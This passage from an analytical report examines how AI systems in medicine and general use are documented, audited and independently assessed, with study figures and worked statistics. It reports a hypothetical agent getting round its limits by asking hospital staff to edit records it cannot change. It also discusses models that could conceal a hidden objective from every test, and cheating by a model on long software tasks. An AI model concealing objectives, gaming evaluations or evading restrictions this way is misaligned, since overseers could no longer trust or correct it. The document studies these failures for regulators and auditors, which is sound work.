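A file also describes particular versions of a model. If the developer updates the model and the file is a month behind, the sponsor's application may describe a version its product no longer uses. The FDA asks how sponsors should detect such changes, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. A predetermined change control plan could cover how the sponsor responds to a change, but the sponsor has to detect it first.

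In 2024 Innolitics suggested rerunning a test every night. Suppose a product normally gets 2% of cases wrong, an unannounced update doubles this to 4%, and the sponsor tests 200 fresh cases a night. If nine or more errors trigger an alarm, false alarms will occur on about 2% of nights. After the update, the alarm will go off on only 41% of nights, but the chance of at least one alarm within four nights is about 88%. A contract requiring the developer to announce updates would alert the sponsor sooner, if the developer agrees to it and complies.

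People also disagree about who should answer for the finished product. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the companies are best placed to evaluate their tools. In Burugupalli and colleagues' account, model providers may be responsible for release documents and security updates, but the sponsor remains accountable for the intended use, the suitability of the data and the decision to accept the risk. To compare sponsors, a regulator needs at least one organisation to answer for the whole claim, and the model's developer can't do that for uses it may not know about.

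### Fields to add

Five more fields would cover most of what a short statement of purpose leaves out. They draw on VITAL's categories and the FDA's questions, though neither source prescribes this list. NIST's draft templates don't cover whole systems and would need most of these fields added. The entries describe a safer version of the invented data-chasing agent.

| Field | What the sponsor writes | Data-chasing agent |
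|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | Every tool, account and connection, and everything each one allows | A read-only database account; an email account that can write only to the 40 hospitals |
| Prohibited actions | What the agent must not do, and what prevents it | Editing records: the account lacks permission. Giving medical advice: an instruction in the prompt |
| Human control points | Who approves or can stop which step, and what they see | The data manager compares each answer with the original email before entering it, and can stop the agent at any time |
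| Logs | What the system records, for how long, and who can read it | Every email, query, error and approval, with software versions, until five years after the trial |
| Suppliers and versions | Each outside model and tool, its version, and how the sponsor learns of changes | One vendor's model, fixed until March; 30 days' notice of changes; a retest on 500 emails before any switch |

Logs are useful for comparison only if they record enough. Burugupalli and colleagues propose recording each run's instructions, the sources the agent retrieved, its intermediate plans, every use of a tool, failed attempts and what human reviewers did. An outsider could then count one sponsor's failures again under another's definition, as with the timed reactions in the Drug A example. The outsider couldn't tell from the final emails alone whether the agent had looked up the wrong patient and reached an acceptable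 result by luck.

The field for prohibited actions needs two parts, the action and how the sponsor prevents it, because sponsors can enforce the same prohibition in different ways. An inspector can confirm in minutes that an account has no permission to edit records, but testing a prompt instruction against giving medical advice takes many attempts to make the agent give it. If two sponsors wrote only "does not edit records", a reader couldn't tell which had removed the permission and which had only told the model not to edit them.

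Even if a sponsor lists every blocked action, an agent may still get round its instructions by combining actions that it may take individually. Burugupalli and colleagues want testers to check for this. The data-chasing agent can't edit the database, but it can email hospital staff and ask them to change a record. Sponsors should therefore also name the outcomes they want to prevent, in this case any change to a trial record without the data manager's approval.

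## Do such requirements produce comparable and truthful records?

A regulator could adopt every field suggested so far and still receive blank, vague or false answers. No regulator appears to require the full set yet, so the best evidence comes from what companies disclose under looser rules.

### Intended-use statements in radiology

Makers of medical devices in the EU must state each device's intended use, which overlaps with the fields for a context of use. Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) published the first systematic check of these statements for radiology AI in *How AI should be used in radiology*. In 2022, they asked the makers of 203 products for their statements and received 157. After removing duplicates and discontinued products, they scored the remaining 139 on six items from international standards.

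| Item mentioned | All 139 products | 107 under the older EU law | 32 under the newer EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the software works | 83% | 87% | 72% |
| Part of the body | 83% | 82% | 84% |
| Medical condition | 64% | 67% | 53% |
| Users | 58% | 54% | 72% |
| Patients | 21% | 18% | 31% |
| Setting | 17% | 17% | 19% |

Only 7 statements mentioned all six items, and 78 mentioned three or fewer. About four in five didn't say which patients the product was for, so a hospital couldn't tell from them whether a chest X-ray tool suits children. The scoring was also generous, because it recorded only whether a statement mentioned an item. For example, "the screening mammograms of the female population" counted as a patient population, though it gives no ages.

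The newer EU law, which replaced the older one in 2021, made no consistent difference. Makers of products under it more often named the users and patients but less often named the medical condition, and with only 32 products, chance could explain some of this. The law's definition of intended purpose doesn't list the six items either, so makers have to look for the required contents in an annex on technical documentation.

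Van Leeuwen and colleagues judged ambiguity by comparing each statement's claims with its disclaimers. Of the 56 statements with disclaimers, 13 were self-contradictory. One chest X-ray tool lists suspected abnormalities and shows where they are, but its maker says it is not a diagnostic device and should not help decide a patient's treatment. A hospital can't tell from this what the maker will take responsibility for.

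These figures describe what makers sent to researchers. Regulators may have received fuller statements, while the makers of 46 products sent the researchers nothing.

*A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a smaller study from 2024, gave 14 radiology products between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points for transparency. The makers of all 14 specified the inputs and outputs. Only 5 said where their training data came from, and 3 explained how people had labelled the data.

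### Public summaries of FDA devices

The American record is much larger. Baser counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices as of 4 September 2026, 76% of them in radiology. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. To learn what evidence supported a device, a reader has to find its public summary.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines the summaries of 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by July 2023. The study design appeared in 53% of the summaries, the sample size in 47%, and the number of test sites in 18%. Only 24% reported sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom the device correctly flags, and 9% compared results between groups, for example by sex or age.

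Because of these gaps, a hospital can rarely compare two devices. If it picked two of the 691 at random, there would be a 6% chance that both summaries reported sensitivity. Newer summaries aren't much better. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that, of the 168 devices the FDA authorised in 2024, fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the device correctly leaves unflagged). Only 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity.

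Even when a sponsor reports the total sample size, readers can't work out how uncertain a device's miss rate is unless they also know how many patients had the disease. The median sample size in Lin and colleagues' study was 300. If 30 of those 300 patients had the disease and the device found all 30, its true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

In 2021 the FDA issued recommendations on transparency and on monitoring for safety and bias, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% for devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% for later ones, but the share reporting safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. There was no comparison group, so the recommendations may have caused neither change. For example, the mix of devices may have shifted towards software that needs no electrical safety tests.

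A gap in a public summary also doesn't prove that the FDA never saw the information. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that manufacturers submit more than the FDA can publish, partly because of confidentiality. The studies therefore show what hospitals can compare, while FDA reviewers may be able to compare much more. Lui and Wang suggest that public summaries name the populations nobody has assessed, which would make the "not assessed" answer public.

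Some disclosure forms request the wrong information. Baser examined 1,391 documents from health technology assessment, the process by which public bodies judge whether a treatment is worth paying for, and found that only 3 disclosed any use of AI. In various surveys, 25% to 81% of people reported using it. These figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who uses AI at work may not have used it on a particular document. But if a tenth of the documents had involved AI, about 139 should have disclosed it.

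Baser's larger complaint is that the forms ask whether AI wrote the text. Reviewers need to know whether it selected the studies, decided which patients to include or wrote the analysis code, and whether the recommendation would change without it. A company that used AI to choose its patients but wrote the report by hand could truthfully answer "no".

### Transparency reports from AI developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each with a definition and an example of an adequate answer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average score of 41 points across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

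The index's history is some evidence that a standard form helps. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37. In 2024 they kept the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports. The average rose to 58, and every company assessed in both years published something new. The two editions covered different numbers of companies, but the companies in the 2024 edition disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

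That improvement may not have lasted. The drop from 58 to 41 in 2025 partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had changed the indicators and raised the standard for several of them. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

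Reporting was also voluntary, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for 6 of the 13 companies. The companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, perhaps because open companies are more willing to prepare them.

Most companies published many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that the companies often gave too little detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data, so readers can't safely compare benchmark scores.

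### Four ways a record can fail

Nearly all these studies measure whether an answer is present. A record can fail in four ways, which the hospital triage tool can illustrate.

| Failure | Example | What a template can do | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Nothing about which patients the tool is for | Reject the form automatically | Very little |
| Vague answer | "Suitable emergency patients" | Demand ages, counts and limits | A reader who knows the subject |
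| False answer | "3 misses in 300 cases", when the logs show 9 | Flag entries that contradict each other | Access to the logs, or a new test |
| True answer that doesn't support the claim | 99% of critical cases caught in typed notes, but nurses will dictate theirs | Put the test and the use side by side | Somebody to judge whether one bears on the other |

A template works well against blank answers and can prevent many vague ones. It exposes only careless falsehoods, such as a test dated March on a version released in June, so a sponsor that invents a consistent set of figures will pass.

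Audits can find some of these inventions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 records contain a serious falsehood and inspectors check 60 at random against the original logs. They have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50, so the regulator would probably learn that some records are false. But each dishonest sponsor has only a 6% chance of being inspected, so the penalty would have to be large to deter it.

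True answers that don't support the claim are hard to notice because nothing in the record is wrong. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) shows how often this could matter. According to HealthDay, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% of the devices to a registered prospective trial, and just three studies had examined outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. The makers hadn't necessarily broken any rule, because most AI devices reach the US market by showing substantial equivalence to an existing device, which doesn't always require new clinical evidence. A summary can therefore report a device's sensitivity accurately without supporting a salesperson's claim that it saves lives.

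### Claims that tests may be unable to settle

For ordinary products, better tests can partly make up for not knowing how a model works. A statement from five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), suggests that opaque products may need stronger evidence of performance, such as tests at several hospitals.

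Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests cannot verify some claims about advanced models. Suppose a developer claims that its model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals its objective during every test would give the same answers as a model without one, so the test record can't distinguish them. Their argument is limited to claims that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or deception. They accept behavioural tests as sufficient evidence of bias, robustness within set bounds, or a particular ability.

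To compare what governments demand with what outsiders can verify, the paper ranks access to a model on five levels: outputs only, added documents, partial access to internals, full access to internals, and "state-embedded" access. For each of 21 laws, guidelines and similar texts, it estimates how much access the accepted evidence assumes and how much independent testers routinely get. The difference is the "audit gap", which is rated green if there is none, amber if a controlled-access arrangement could close it, and red if the tools now in wide use could not.

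Of the seven main cases, California's SB 53 is rated red and Singapore's testing framework is rated partly green. The other five are rated amber, including the EU AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models.

The ratings are less reliable than the argument behind them. Seth and Sankarapu checked only 4 of the 21 entries against the original legal text. In their main table, they list the same access for SB 53 and the EU duties but rate one red and the other amber. Elsewhere they place SB 53 higher on the scale because of its claims about catastrophic capabilities. They also say California dropped civil penalties when it replaced an earlier bill, although SB 53 has them too.

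These laws also may not demand proof that hidden objectives are absent. SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the assessments they carried out, and a developer can do that honestly without such proof. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can comply with the law even when nobody can verify the underlying claim.

Their central point holds if models can hide an objective perfectly. If models sometimes reveal it, a clean test result is still some evidence that a model has no hidden objective. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective and a set of tests exposes 60% of those models. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to about 4%. If the tests expose none of them, it stays at 10%.

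The developer therefore needs to know how often its tests work, which it can measure only on models whose hidden objectives somebody already knows. In one blind exercise of this kind, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did much better than a team without access to the model's data. But an objective that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that emerged during training.

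Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot in which an outside verifier would examine a model's internals on secure computers and publish the result even if unfavourable. The verifier's tools would include a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity. In one published test, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At those rates, if only one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, about ten in every eleven flags will be false alarms.

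They consider probes feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but some of the other evidence they want cannot yet be obtained for the largest models. They admit that a probe can give repeatable results and still lead to a wrong interpretation of the model. If the pilot fails, they would have regulators ask for narrower claims. For example, a developer could write that it found no hidden objective using tests that exposed 60% of planted ones. That claim is weaker than "the model has no hidden objectives", but others could check it.

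### A case for each use of the evidence

In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make the related argument that, for much simpler systems, more data of the same kind can't show which of two explanations is right if both predict exactly the same data.

They imagine an employer whose software predicts whether an applicant would stay for a year. The employer wants to reject low scorers automatically, and its managers describe a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The employer is making three claims: that low scorers leave sooner, that they lack diligence, and that rejecting them improves recruitment. Even if the forecasts are accurate, people may have left because of night shifts or a bad supervisor. The employer also has no retention data on the people it never hired, so it can't assume that the forecasts work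 for all applicants.

The employer could truthfully complete a standard template with the version, number of cases, error rate and confidence level, but these entries would all concern the forecast and wouldn't support the claim about diligence. Mukundan and colleagues therefore conclude that a completed checklist gives no assurance by itself.

They propose a "validity case" for each claim that affects people's rights or opportunities. The institution answers seven questions:

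- What claim will support the decision?
- Do the data mean what the institution says they mean?
- What could undermine the inference?
- Why does the evidence apply to these people in this setting?
- How much reliance does it justify?
- Who must answer a challenge?
- When must reliance change?

An assessor then makes one of four findings.

| Finding | What follows |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | The institution rewrites or withdraws it |
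| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is too weak | It gathers more evidence, narrows the use or doesn't rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | It may use the system only in that way, with monitoring |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails | It suspends the use, investigates and reconsiders past decisions |

In the hiring example, the employer would have to stop describing low scorers as lacking diligence. It could not reject them automatically until it had evidence about all applicants and about the policy's effects.

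Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean et al. with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. Language models did well when researchers tested them alone, but people who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people who used their usual sources. A developer could truthfully report only the model's own score, but readers would learn little from it about what happens when patients use the product.

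The seven questions are also a template, which a company could fill with fluent but empty text. The main addition is an assessor whose finding has set consequences. Kapusta and colleagues' assurance case also requires the reasoning that links evidence to claim, but the validity case goes further in specifying what an institution must do when that reasoning fails.

Assessors may disagree, though. Suppose the employer uses the score only to decide whom to interview first. One assessor might accept that as a limited use, while another might find the evidence too weak because applicants at the bottom of the list rarely get an interview. Mukundan and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether assessors reach consistent findings, as with VITAL's risk ratings.

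### Who can check the record?

False answers and weak reasoning are easier to find if someone other than the sponsor looks for them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a process for outside assessors at Carnegie Mellon University. The assessors interview people in each role, from executives to users and affected communities, and collect data, code and documents. They then use a rubric to grade how the organisation built the system and how well the system turned out.

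The overall grade has four levels, and the lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This level is useful to a regulator because a sponsor that withholds its records gets a visible grade rather than none.

The team tried the process on two real systems. It interviewed four employees at a large company about a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already abandoned. It also interviewed seven people about a tool that a public agency was testing to help allocate housing assistance. At the company, a manager described pressure from the business to show that it was doing something with AI. In the housing project, a user wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out. A form limited to accuracy figures would probably have missed both problems.

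Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts, who generally found the process sound and learnable after a ten-minute presentation. Some warned that assessors' judgements could differ. One couldn't imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to such an assessment.

This is early evidence. Members of the research team ran both trials themselves and changed the interview questions after the first. They didn't collect data, performance results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. The trials can't show whether the process would catch a false accuracy figure.

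Some of the largest AI developers have given outside assessors closer access. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessment as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this work.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the raw text the models write while reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers couldn't see the redacted material, but they knew that an independent reviewer had judged whether it mattered.

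In May 2026, METR (2026) published an updated review of part of an Anthropic risk report. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the review anticipated. It had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from that version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on non-public evidence.

Publication terms can be stricter. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR reported that its measurement of how well the model handled long software tasks depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. OpenAI let this unflattering result through, but readers can't know what a company with a right of approval would have blocked.

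Two later arrangements give assessors more freedom. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
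| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a "railfree" version and the raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Set by an agreed scope for each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

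These arrangements weaken one part of Seth and Sankarapu's comparison, which assumed the access testers routinely had in 2024 and 2025. They don't show that testers can now rule out hidden objectives. The access is also voluntary, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish. A regulator comparing two developers would need to know what each assessor could see and what the company could remove, because "independently assessed" might mean six people with staff-level access or a week with the public product.

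### Do standard records improve decisions?

None of these studies compared decisions made with and without standard documentation. They show whether companies disclosed more, or whether interviews uncovered problems, but a regulator also needs to know whether standard documentation helps its officials approve fewer bad products and reject fewer good ones. Kim and colleagues call for comparing teams that use their framework with teams that keep their existing practices. Mukundan and colleagues want researchers to test whether validity cases lead to better decisions.

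A regulator could test, without waiting years for products to fail, whether a standard template helps reviewers catch flaws. It could take old submissions, plant one serious flaw in each, such as a follow-up period that is too short, and give half the reviewers the original format and the other half the template. If reviewers caught 50% of the flaws in the original format and 70% with the template, about 93 reviews in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study should also include sound submissions, because reviewers would also catch more flaws if the template just made them suspicious of everything.
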